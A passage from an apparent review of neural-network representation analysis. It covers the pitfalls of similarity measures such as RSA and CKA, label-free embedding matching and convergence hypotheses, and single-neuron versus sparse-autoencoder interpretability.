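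To show how much the unconstrained solutions can vary, Braun and colleagues chose one whose hidden vectors form the shape of an elephant. The network still places every item correctly in a hierarchy of categories. Neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs rules out such a solution. When they let networks drift through the unconstrained solutions, the RSA correlations between the networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. Even the two constrained types generally have different similarity matrices, so comparing them gives an imperfect score for identical functions.

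They also tried this with a ReLU network of 1,024 hidden units that recognised handwritten digits. They reshaped its activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted digit for any image. Other changes also scrambled the similarity matrix while preserving the outputs exactly. When they added noise to the weights, networks with rescaled, duplicated or useless extra units lost accuracy sooner than the original.

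Ordinary training is unlikely to produce elephants, so these examples show only what is possible. Less contrived cases also exist. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) cites recurrent networks of different designs that solved a task by similar steps but arranged their activations differently. It also cites work in which the order of learning several tasks biased how activations were arranged. A low score between two networks is therefore weak evidence that their contents differ, unless there is independent reason to think that both are of a type whose similarity structure the task fixes. The proofs cover only linear networks, so for large current models that reason would have to come from experiments.

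### Same distances, different properties

Balloons and light bulbs are both glossy and have similar shapes, while dogs differ from them in both respects. For a set of objects like this, a network that responds only to gloss and one that responds only to shape would have similar dissimilarity matrices. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this the mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*.

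Their simplest demonstration uses points in a plane as inputs. The similarity of two inputs depends on the distance between them in one simulated system and on the angle between them in the other. When the inputs cluster around (1, 8) and (8, 1), the clusters are far apart and also lie in different directions, so the two systems' similarity scores are highly correlated. When the clusters are around (1, 1) and (8, 8), they are just as far apart but lie in the same direction, and the correlation is low. The researchers call this dependence on the choice of inputs the modulation effect.

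They then built a false match between two image classifiers. Both were VGG-16 networks trained to sort photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories and 5,000 training images in each. One was trained on the ordinary photographs, and the other on photographs in which the position of a single altered pixel indicated the category. The pixel was in the same place in every photograph of a ship, in another place for dogs, and so on. The researchers chose the ten positions so that the distances between them correlated above 0.90 with the distances between categories in the ordinary network. For comparison, they trained other networks using pixel positions whose distances were unrelated to, or negatively correlated with, those in the ordinary network.

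The networks trained with pixels classified images perfectly with the pixel and barely better than chance without it, so they had learned almost nothing about ships or dogs. Yet on images with the pixel, the network with matching pixel placements had about as high a similarity score with the ordinary network as two ordinary networks have with each other. The networks with other placements had much lower scores. On images without the pixel, all the pixel-trained networks had low scores.

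The networks with other placements are evidence against the idea that the matching network learned the same representation as the ordinary one and merely used it differently. They learned the same kind of trick, but their scores fell once the geometry of the pixels no longer copied that of the categories.

Recordings from animals gave the same result. The researchers took 3,200 images in eight categories, marked each category with a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and compared networks with recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of two macaques. A network that relied entirely on the patches matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as a network trained on natural photographs did.

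In all these cases, the researchers had designed the confound to copy a known matrix, which is unlikely to happen by accident. To address this objection, they used data from human brains and images in six categories, such as human faces and animal bodies. This time they placed the pixels by hand, following only the hierarchy of the categories. The pixels for living things were closer to one another than to those for inanimate things, and the pixels for faces were close together. This arrangement scored as high as a normally trained network, while random placements scored significantly lower.

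Real photographs have a similar hierarchy, since dogs resemble cats more than ships in colour, texture and shape. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences are "not just possible but also probable". That claim is stronger than their evidence, as they also say they can't tell whether such confounds explain any published result. They have established that a high score on one set of natural images does not distinguish a network that responds to shape from one that responds to something that varies with shape.

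A holist might accept that the matching networks represent the same things. If representing something is just a matter of having the right relations among internal states, two systems with the same relations represent alike by definition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the relations change with the test images, so the holist would have to say that two networks share their contents on one set of images but not on another. Churchland's revised theory can reject the match more easily because it also requires the right causes, and dogs cause the pattern in one network while a pixel causes it in the other.

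### Layers that divide the work differently

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, changed how a task was divided among a layer's units while keeping the layer's similarity scores the same. They trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits. For some networks, they added a training penalty that pushed hidden units that preferred the same digit to respond alike. The networks got about 98.5 percent of digits right with or without the penalty. The table gives averages over 20 networks of each type, and the three similarity scores compare each type with ordinary networks.

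| Measure | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Linear CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity in the organisation of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 0.318 | 0.282 |

For the third measure, the researchers treated each unit as a point whose position depends on its responses to the inputs, and compared the shapes of the resulting clouds. Without the penalty, the units formed a continuum, and most responded to several digits. With the penalty, they formed groups of specialized units, and units that responded most to the same digit were also more strongly connected.

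RSA and CKA missed this difference because both ignore rotations, and Networks 1 and 2 differ by a rotation. If content belongs to the pattern of activity as a whole, the two groups of networks may well share their contents, in which case there is no false match.

The blurred digits are better evidence because the networks behaved differently on them, but the difference is less than four percentage points and both groups did badly. RSA scores for the blurred images might have shown this difference, in which case this would be another example of a score that depends on the test inputs.

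They also found that, in recordings from the retina and visual cortex of mice, a well-chosen 5 percent of the cells was enough to give scores close to those for the whole population. For RSA and CKA, even a random selection was enough. We therefore can't infer from a high score how many of the units help to produce the shared structure.

### What activations alone cannot determine

The comparing system and the ordinary classifier built on Network 1 have the same dissimilarity matrix, but only the comparing system uses the distances. *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) proves a related limit on every measure calculated from activations alone, including RSA and CKA. That result is about how the output layer changes during training.

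Suppose that we freeze Network 1's hidden layer and train new output units on the same photographs for two tasks. One task uses the outputs "animal" and "vehicle", and the other uses "small" and "large". The correction to each outgoing weight is proportional to the hidden unit's activation value multiplied by the error of the output unit:

$$\Delta w_{ki} \propto e_k\, h_i$$

In the first task, only "animal" and "vehicle" have errors, and in the second only "small" and "large" do, so the two tasks never change the same weight. Sweeney's measure of how well their corrections align is 0, and it is 1 when a task is compared with itself. But the hidden activations are identical in both comparisons, so any score based on them is too, and no formula can recover the alignment from that score.

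He found the same problem in language models. When he kept the prompts the same and changed only the words that counted as answers, the activations could not distinguish the tasks. A method based on activations picked the best task to learn from 20 percent of the time, the rate expected by chance. A method that also used the errors picked it 66.7 percent of the time.

Sweeney does not claim that CKA is always uninformative. In one set of comparisons with a vision transformer, it had a correlation of 0.43 with the alignment of the corrections. The proof is not directly about content, but its reasoning applies to anything that depends on the weights after a layer, including how later layers use the activations. Identical activations are compatible with different later weights, so activations alone can't establish what the later layers use.

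### Scores that are high by chance

Some false matches involve no shared structure at all. The ordinary formula for CKA gives high scores to unrelated random activations when the units far outnumber the inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the expected score. When both networks have $P$ units and the researcher uses $N$ inputs, it simplifies to

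$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{P}{P+N+1}$$

Two 1,000-unit networks that have nothing in common should score about 0.91 when compared on 100 inputs and about 0.09 when compared on 10,000.

CKA can give unrelated networks a high similarity score because random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular and have nearly the same length. Their matrix of dot products therefore has large values on the diagonal and values close to zero everywhere else, whatever the network. CKA compares two such matrices, which are almost alike. A debiased version of CKA removes the effect of the diagonal and gives unrelated networks a score close to zero.

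Murphy and colleagues compared image classifiers with brain activity recorded while people looked at pictures. They shuffled the brain data so that each response was paired with the wrong picture, which should have destroyed any match. Ordinary CKA hardly fell for brain scans and didn't fall at all for recordings of the brain's magnetic fields. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data. With the correct pictures, it showed a small match for the scans and none for the magnetic recordings.

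Recording only some of the units causes the opposite error, a score that is too low, as Chun and colleagues show. If the activity of two identical populations varies equally along 300 dimensions, and researchers record 200 units from each, the usual debiased CKA gives about 0.40 instead of 1. The bias grows with the number of dimensions, so a low score may only mean that the activity varies along many dimensions and researchers recorded few units.

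Searching for the best-matching layers can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 have 2,304. The highest score tends to rise by chance as the number of pairs grows, so deeper networks can look more alike just because they have more layers to compare.

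*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for both width and depth with a permutation test that repeats the whole analysis after each shuffle, including the search for the highest score. It then measures how far the real score exceeds the shuffled ones. The paper applies this test to the hypothesis that networks converge on the same representation of the world as they get larger, even if some learn from images and others from text. After the correction, most of the convergence reported by CKA and similar measures disappeared. Networks trained on images and networks trained on text still had similar near neighbours for each input, but the distances between those neighbours did not match. Some earlier evidence that large models share their contents therefore came from the models' size, and the remaining evidence supports a weaker claim about neighbourhoods.

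### The case for the scores

Defenders of similarity scores can reply that the scores should not be expected to prove a shared mechanism. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* presents RSA as a generalisation of linear decoding, and Harvey and colleagues give CKA a precise interpretation in terms of linear decoding too.

Suppose that a readout unit has to produce some target value for each input, and let $\mathbf{z}$ be the list of targets. The unit computes a weighted sum of the activation values in $X$, the same matrix as in the formula for CKA. We choose the weights that match the targets best, subject to a penalty on large weights. The best weights are proportional to $X^\top\mathbf{z}$, so the unit's outputs are proportional to $XX^\top\mathbf{z}$. For the other network they are proportional to $YY^\top\mathbf{z}$. To see how well the two readouts agree, we take the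 dot product of their outputs, and then average over random targets:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{z}^\top XX^\top YY^\top \mathbf{z}\big] = \sum_{i,j}(XX^\top)_{ij}(YY^\top)_{ij}$$

When the activations are centred, the numerator of linear CKA measures how well the best readouts from the two networks agree, averaged over all possible linear tasks, when large weights are penalised.

On this interpretation, the score of 0.22 for the two versions of Network 1 reflects a real difference between them. A readout with a limit on the overall size of its weights would recover kind much more strongly than size from the original layer, and size more strongly than kind from the rescaled one. If the penalty is on the readout's activity instead of its weights, the same derivation gives canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which gives the two versions a score of 1. Which score is appropriate depends on whether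 large weights are a real burden for the system. They may be in a brain, which has to build and maintain its synapses, but in the rescaled network the next layer already has whatever weights it needs.

Harvey and colleagues ask what similar geometry implies about similar function and answer, "Potentially, not very much." They do defend a link between the two, but it assumes that what a linear readout could extract is at least a rough guide to what the system does.

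Other defences need stronger assumptions. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two networks as representationally similar if their activations are equally useful for reconstructing the entire input. This guarantees that the activations are equally useful for every task that depends only on the input. The reverse doesn't hold, because two networks can support the same task after discarding different irrelevant details. The definition sets a much stricter test than a high RSA score. The network that relied on pixels would presumably fail it because it didn't use most of the photograph.

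*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that researchers can use the similarity of activations as a proxy for the similarity of the circuits that produce them. It assumes that a small change in a circuit causes only a proportionate change in the activations, and that the important parts of the circuit can be recovered from the activations. The second assumption fails in the false matches above. Where researchers can justify that assumption independently, they can infer more from a similarity score.

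The defence succeeds for the scores themselves, but it does not in general justify inferring content from them, because the fact that someone could build a readout does not show that the network has one.

### Controls for claims about content

A researcher who wants to argue from a similarity score to a claim about content can guard against these errors in several ways:

- Shuffle the inputs of one network and repeat the entire analysis, including any search for the best layer. Murphy and colleagues also recommend a comparison with random activations of the same size, and debiased CKA in place of the ordinary version.
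- Train several networks from different initial weights, some small and some large. If their distances vary while their outputs agree, the outputs don't depend on any particular set of distances.
- Multiply the activation vectors by the next layer's weights before measuring distances, in the spirit of Shea's processing topography analysis. In a linear network, $\|W_2(\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j)\|$ is the same for every choice of $Q$. For the output unit that identifies large objects, cat and dog are 20 apart and cat and car 0 apart, both before and after the rescaling.
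- Choose inputs for which rival explanations make different predictions, such as glossy dogs and matt light bulbs. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024), the researchers likewise call for studies that manipulate images on the basis of a theory.
- Score templates for the rival properties as well as for the favoured one. Dujmović and colleagues consider RSA useful when each template expresses a clear hypothesis. Their main objection is to comparisons between two complex systems, where nobody knows which properties produced either matrix.
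- Check that the method can identify the right answer when the researcher knows it. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) describes the standard procedure, which is to generate artificial data from each candidate model in turn and see whether the analysis picks out the model that produced them.
- Change the activations and observe the output, using a change for which the proposed content predicts a particular error.

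## Can content be identified from structure alone, without labelled inputs?

To compare two dissimilarity matrices, a researcher pairs the row for cat in one with the row for cat in the other. This requires knowing which input produced each activation vector. Without those labels, the researcher would have only the distances between points. To work out which point was the cat, they would have to match the unlabelled points to something whose labels they know, such as a calendar, a set of human judgements or another network.

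### The ring without its labels

Suppose a network places the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle of radius 1. Neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, days two steps apart are 1.56 apart, and days three steps apart are 1.95 apart. Every row of the dissimilarity matrix contains each of these distances twice, so nothing in the matrix distinguishes Monday's row from the others.

There are 5,040 ways to assign the names of the seven days to seven points. Of these, 14 preserve every distance, because an assignment that fits the calendar can be rotated to any of seven positions, with or without reflecting it, and still fit. If we choose one of these 14 at random, we will name one day correctly on average, because the right assignment gets all seven days, the other six rotations get none, and each of the seven reflections gets exactly one. Choosing at random from all 5,040 would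 also get one day right on average.

Uneven spacing can help identify which day each point represents. If Saturday and Sunday are closer together than other neighbours, only two assignments fit: the right one and its mirror image, which swaps Saturday with Sunday, Friday with Monday, and Thursday with Tuesday. If Sunday is also further from Monday than Friday is from Saturday, only the right assignment fits.

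Links to other concepts can also rule out rotations and reflections of the ring. Suppose the network also has a point for "church", off the ring and close to Sunday. Even without a label, this point distinguishes one day from the rest, which rules out everything except the reflection that keeps Sunday in place. A second point near Friday, such as "payday", rules out that reflection too, provided that the two new points are at different distances from their days.

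Irregularities in a structure help us identify its content only if they also occur in whatever we match it to. The ring that Gupta and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1-8B had uneven gaps between the days of the week. Days in the calendar are evenly spaced, so we can't use those gaps to work out which point is Monday. We could use them to match the ring to one in another model, but only if the other ring is uneven in the same places.

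### Matching two distance matrices

The usual method for label-free matching is Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two dissimilarity matrices of the same size whose rows are in unknown orders. The method looks for a table $\Gamma$, in which $\Gamma_{ik}$ is the weight given to matching item $i$ in the first system with item $k$ in the second. Each item has the same total weight to distribute. The best table is the one that minimises

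$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} (D_{ij} - D'_{kl})^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

If we match $i$ with $k$ and $j$ with $l$, the distance between $i$ and $j$ should be about the same as that between $k$ and $l$, and any difference increases the sum. The search starts from an initial table and changes it step by step until no small change reduces the sum. It can easily stop at a poor solution, so researchers repeat it from many starting points and keep the table with the lowest sum. They use the labels only after that, to check how many items the table matched correctly.

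If the two systems use different scales, their distances will differ even when their arrangements match. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) describes how to correct for this by replacing each similarity in one system with the value of the same rank in the other before matching.

A matching can fit perfectly, with a total of zero, and still be wrong. The points of Networks 1 and 3 form the same rectangle, but with the dog and the car swapped. Four matchings between them fit perfectly. Two of these match two objects correctly, and the other two match none correctly.

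*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023) applied the method to 93 colours. In the study, 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness rated how different the two colours in a pair looked. Two OpenAI language models did the same from the colours' numerical codes. The researchers also calculated distances between the colours in two standard colour spaces, LAB and RGB. The table compares each system with the people with typical vision, where chance is about 1 percent.

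| System | Rank correlation, with labels | Colours matched correctly, without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB colour space | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB colour space | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4 and the LAB colour space have similar correlations but very different matching rates. As with Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks, a high correlation may reflect agreement only about broad groups, while label-free matching requires enough detail to tell one red from another. Label-free matching is therefore a much stricter test of shared structure than RSA. The GPT-4 distances come from judgements, though, so they don't show how its activations are arranged.

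### From images to words

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, tried to match categories in image models with the same categories in language models. For each category, such as cats, they averaged an image model's vectors over many photographs and a language model's vectors over several phrases. They then searched for the one-to-one matching that made the distances between categories most alike in the two models. Ten categories have about 3.6 million possible matchings, few enough to check them all.

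Most pairs of models did better than the 10 percent expected by chance. The best results came from DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, which reached 80 percent on one collection of photographs and 100 percent on another with the same ten categories. The researchers also grouped unlabelled photographs into clusters and matched the clusters to category names. This gave the right name for up to 51 percent of the photographs.

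Larger sets were harder to match. Schnaus and colleagues accurately matched sets of up to about 40 categories, but they had used the labels to choose sets whose image and text distances agreed when correctly paired. The results for larger sets therefore show that some can be matched, but not that someone could find those sets without labels.

The search for the best-fitting matching often fails. In a ten-category problem where that matching was entirely correct, a standard optimal-transport solver never found it and got 33.5 percent of categories right. So a low matching rate may be due to a weak search rather than a difference in structure. Schnaus and colleagues also say that symmetry can cause errors, as in the ring.

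### Translating text embeddings without pairs

A text embedding is a vector that a model produces for a whole passage, usually to help a search engine find passages with similar meanings. The individual numbers in two models' embeddings of the same sentence normally have nothing in common. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), researchers had already aligned word embeddings across languages as different as English and Finnish without a dictionary, and had extended such methods to speech and text.

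Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for whole passages with a method called vec2vec. They gave it a million embeddings from each of two models, made from different passages, so no passage appeared in both sets. A small network carries each embedding into a shared space and out again into either model's space. Its training combines four goals:

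- A second network tries to tell translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator learns to fool it.
- An embedding that goes into the shared space and back to its own model should come out unchanged.
- An embedding translated into the other model's space and back should also come out unchanged.
- Translation should preserve the dot products between pairs of embeddings.

The first goal makes the translated cloud of points resemble the real one, but a translator could meet it while sending passages about football to the region for cookery. The last goal makes this less likely, because football and cookery relate differently to everything else.

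To test a translator, the researchers found the nearest of 8,192 real embeddings to each translated one and checked whether both came from the same passage. The table leaves out pairs among three models that were all built from BERT, because the test was too easy for them: their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation.

| Test | Passages matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Passages like those used in training | 82–100% |
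| Tweets (only 800 candidates) | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60% |
| Translation to or from CLIP, trained on images and text | 0–72% |
| Only 10,000 embeddings from one of the models | 1% |

Training was also unreliable. In a separate test, 14 of 15 runs succeeded for two related models, but only 3 of 15 did for two unrelated ones. The main results come from the best of several runs. Gromov-Wasserstein matching almost always failed on pairs of unrelated models, even though Jha and colleagues gave it embeddings of the same passages.

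Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, got better results with a simpler method, and its steps make it clearer what the structure contributes:

1. Centre each model's embeddings, scale them to length 1, and sort them into 20 clusters.
2. Measure the similarity between every pair of cluster centres within each model, which gives two 20-by-20 tables.
3. Find the matching of clusters that makes the two tables most alike. Repeat the first three steps 30 times, because any one matching may be poor.
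4. Describe every passage by its similarities to the matched centres, and pair it with the average of the 50 most similar passages from the other model.
5. Find the rotation or reflection that best carries one set onto the other, then improve it by repeatedly finding new neighbours and refitting.

This method matched 96 to 100 percent of passages. It used 60,000 sentences and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics card. One pair of models needed 30 clusters instead of 20, and the method still sometimes failed, with accuracy dropping to about 90 percent.

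That a near-rotation succeeds is good evidence that these models have similar distances between embeddings. It also means that the Gromov-Wasserstein failures were largely failures of search. But the structures are far from identical. After centring, the average cosine similarity between a translated embedding and the real one was only 0.49 to 0.71. The real embedding was still nearly always the closest to the translated one, because unrelated vectors in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

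These conditions are favourable because the models perform the same kind of task and the two sets of passages came from the same source. Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data.

### Do networks converge on one structure?

Their hypothesis is a stronger version of one that Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that as networks become more capable, their similarity structures converge, even if some learn from images and others from text. Under this hypothesis, images, text and brain activity are projections of one underlying reality, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains.

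The main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Huh and colleagues found each picture's ten nearest neighbours in an image model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, and counted how many the two sets shared. More capable language models shared more neighbours with image models. The trend was only weak when similarity was measured with centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead.

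*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* applied a permutation test to 204 pairs of models, which removed most of the apparent convergence in CKA. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. The paper therefore proposes a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

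In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. A set of 1,024 pictures may contain only a few cars, so both models place the same ones nearest to a photograph of a car. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbours in the image model can be cars in the same pose, while those in the language model can be captions about the same make of car. DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama shared 13.5 percent of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 pictures, and 0.8 percent among 15 million. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data showed no such drop. Recent, stronger language models also did not continue the upward trend in agreement.

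If the number of neighbours grows with the collection, the overlap stays about the same. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore attributes the drop at least partly to scale. The ten nearest of 15 million items are much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024, so the larger test compares the models in finer detail. That explains the drop but still leaves a problem for Huh and colleagues' hypothesis, because two models that had really converged would agree in fine detail as well.

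Shi and colleagues also doubt that the corrected CKA scores rule out convergence in distances. Those scores use the best-matching layers, and the correction subtracts a chance level that rises with the number of dimensions the activations occupy. For one family of language models, this turned a correlation of 0.68 between CKA and model size into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend did not reverse.

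*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proposes separating relations, such as which points are near each other, from agreement on exact distances. It measures large-scale relations with minimum spanning trees, each of which is the shortest set of links that joins all the points. But every such tree contains each point's link to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 percent of those shared by image and language models' trees. The trees are therefore weak evidence of agreement beyond close neighbours.

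The evidence supports convergence on broad categories across images and text. Whether distances also converge is unresolved, and agreement on fine detail is low.

### The world or the training data?

Two networks can share a structure because both have learned about the world, or because they learned from similar data. Suppose every text ever written described whales as fish. Language models trained on separate collections of text would all place whales among the fish, and a researcher could translate between their embeddings without labels, even though the models all made the same mistake.

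*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests reading the hypothesis more modestly, as the claim that networks converge on a statistical model of whatever produces their observations. For a language model, those sources include people's writing habits as well as the things they write about. GPT-4's match with human colour judgements could come from training on what people with typical vision have written about colours.

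Image and text models can agree for superficial reasons, even where shared training data is a less obvious explanation, as with DINOv2 and language models. Schnaus and colleagues found that distances between images partly matched the language model's distances even when they were computed from randomly initialised image networks or raw pixels. They suggest this is because related categories often have similar backgrounds, such as green landscapes behind farm animals. Trained image networks matched the language model more closely, so training increases the agreement, but some of the shared structure is present before the image network learns anything.

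*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a more extreme result for language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. CKA was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. The paper concludes that the similarity left after training is a residue of shared architecture and data statistics. The comparison shows that a score of 0.612 alone is no evidence of learning, but the paper's conclusion goes too far, because training could have replaced one shared structure with another. Untrained networks may be similar because they roughly preserve the distances between their inputs, and trained networks may be similar because they have learned to make the same distinctions.

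The paper also found that similarity was concentrated in the layers before the models settled on an answer and was greatest on problems they failed to solve. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that similarity depends on the test data as well as the models, and that researchers disagree about what the models are converging towards. A better test would give two groups of models text about different invented worlds, written in the same style. If the models' structures matched the facts of each world rather than the style, shared writing habits could not explain that match.

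### What causal links add

Even a structure with no symmetries doesn't determine what it represents. A ring of seven points fits the days of the week, but it fits the seven notes of a major scale equally well, because they also repeat in a cycle. This is a milder form of Newman's objection, since the ring was not made to fit the notes.

Label-free translation still depends on knowing what one model's inputs were. Jha and colleagues could embed any text with the second model, so they knew what its points stood for, and translation let them interpret the first model's points too. If they had known neither model's inputs, they would have had two matching clouds of points and no way to tell what either was about.

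If causal links fix the contents of a few points, structure can be enough to identify the others. If we know which point the word "Sunday" produces, only two of the 14 assignments remain, and if we also know which point "Monday" produces, only one does. Dar describes an earlier method that works this way, locating each point by its similarities to a small set of labelled anchors.

Causal links are also needed to identify errors. Suppose a network has learned the days of the week with Tuesday and Wednesday swapped. The seven points still form a perfect ring. A method that assigns whichever labels fit best will label the Tuesday point "Wednesday" and the Wednesday point "Tuesday", so the network will seem to have made no mistake. We can say that it has misplaced Tuesday only if something other than position makes a point represent Tuesday, such as the word "Tuesday" producing it.

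## How does this differ from assigning content to single units?

Researchers could also use a unit that responded only to Tuesday to determine which point represents Tuesday. They could then read the day from one activation value without measuring any distances. For several years, most researchers who study the internals of language models believed that such units were rare. In 2026, several groups published evidence that they are more common than previously believed.

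### What each approach claims

Assigning content to a unit means making a claim about one axis of activation space, namely that the unit's activation value tracks something we can describe, such as vowels, and that later layers use that value accordingly. This leaves out anything that exists only in the relations between units, such as size in Network 2.

Someone who assigns content to a similarity structure makes no claim about the axes. Networks 1 and 2 differ only by a rotation, so they have the same structure, although their units would get different descriptions. But the distances don't show which units produce them or which connections use them. A researcher can switch off a unit to see what it does, but there is no equivalent test for a distance.

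In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) name three results that would have counted against interpreting a transformer's neurons one at a time. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, and the meaningful parts would instead be groups, directions or manifolds. Each neuron might respond strongly to inputs too varied for a short description to cover. Or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when the neuron fires.

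A similarity structure carries content only if the network's later processing depends on it, which isn't the case for Braun and colleagues' elephant-shaped activations.

### Why the axes can be special

If the next layer only computes weighted sums, its weights can undo any rotation of the activations. An activation function such as ReLU prevents this because it acts on each unit separately.

Suppose two units have totals of 2 and −1. ReLU turns (2, −1) into (2, 0), which erases how far below zero the second total was. If we first rotate the same vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (2.12, 0.71), and ReLU leaves it unchanged. The rotation preserves every distance between vectors before the activation function, but it changes which information ReLU discards.

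Researchers call a set of axes privileged when the design of the network encourages features to line up with them. In a transformer, the neurons are privileged axes because each has an activation function. The residual stream shouldn't have privileged axes, because the layers add their outputs to it and read it through weighted sums. In practice, some of its axes do stand out. Anthropic researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the updates for each dimension separately.

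A privileged axis may still have no simple meaning. The activation function makes training more likely to align features with individual neurons, but other factors may favor mixing several features in one neuron.

### Why researchers gave up on single units

Some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. The best-known example is a unit in Inception v1, an early image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

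The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. A layer with two units can store three features along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, the activation vector is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU in the next layer turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two features are both present, the result is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so each appears at half strength. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

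Under this hypothesis, a unit's responses are a mixture and the real features are directions that researchers have to find. Bricken and colleagues looked for them with a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation vector as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a learned direction, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large values of $f_i$, so that only a few features are active at a time. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and studied 4,096 of the resulting features in detail. Most of these were much easier to describe than the neurons.

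Polysemantic units don't prove superposition, though. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists other possible causes of polysemanticity, including features that are perpendicular but don't line up with the units. Network 2, for example, has enough units for its two features, but both units respond to a mixture of kind and size.

Bricken and colleagues found another cause of polysemanticity when they tried to prevent superposition by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a single unit that is either on or off and four equally likely situations, each followed by a different word. If the unit comes on only in the first situation, the model can predict the next word with certainty there but must split its probability among three words otherwise, for an average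 loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3$, or 0.82. If the unit comes on in the first two situations, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the polysemantic unit gives better predictions, with a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69.

### Counting the neurons a task needs

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly and leave an error that nobody can interpret. The autoencoders' features can also be polysemantic, and using them to follow a model through training takes extra computation. Arora and colleagues therefore asked whether neurons would work as well.

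Their main test used Llama 3.1 8B and sentences in which the verb has to agree with the subject, such as "The parents are". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for the correct form, kept the top-ranked neurons, and fixed all the others at their average values. The share of the preference that survives is the circuit's faithfulness,

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

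where $m$ is the size of the preference, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the selected neurons working normally, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron fixed. They also did the reverse, fixing only the selected neurons, which should remove the preference.

With about 200 neurons, both results were nearly perfect. Earlier comparisons favoured sparse autoencoders partly because researchers measured the MLP block's output after it was mapped back to the axes of the residual stream. Measuring the neurons right after the activation function made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A more accurate estimate of each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap.

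This is strong evidence that the neuron axes are better places to look than the axes of the residual stream, but weaker evidence about what individual neurons mean. The agreement task is simple, and 200 neurons could control it together without any of them having a clear description. The second case study gives stronger evidence about meaning. It used a task that asks for the capital of the state containing a given city. Small sets of neurons carried particular steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

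### Rereading the old examples

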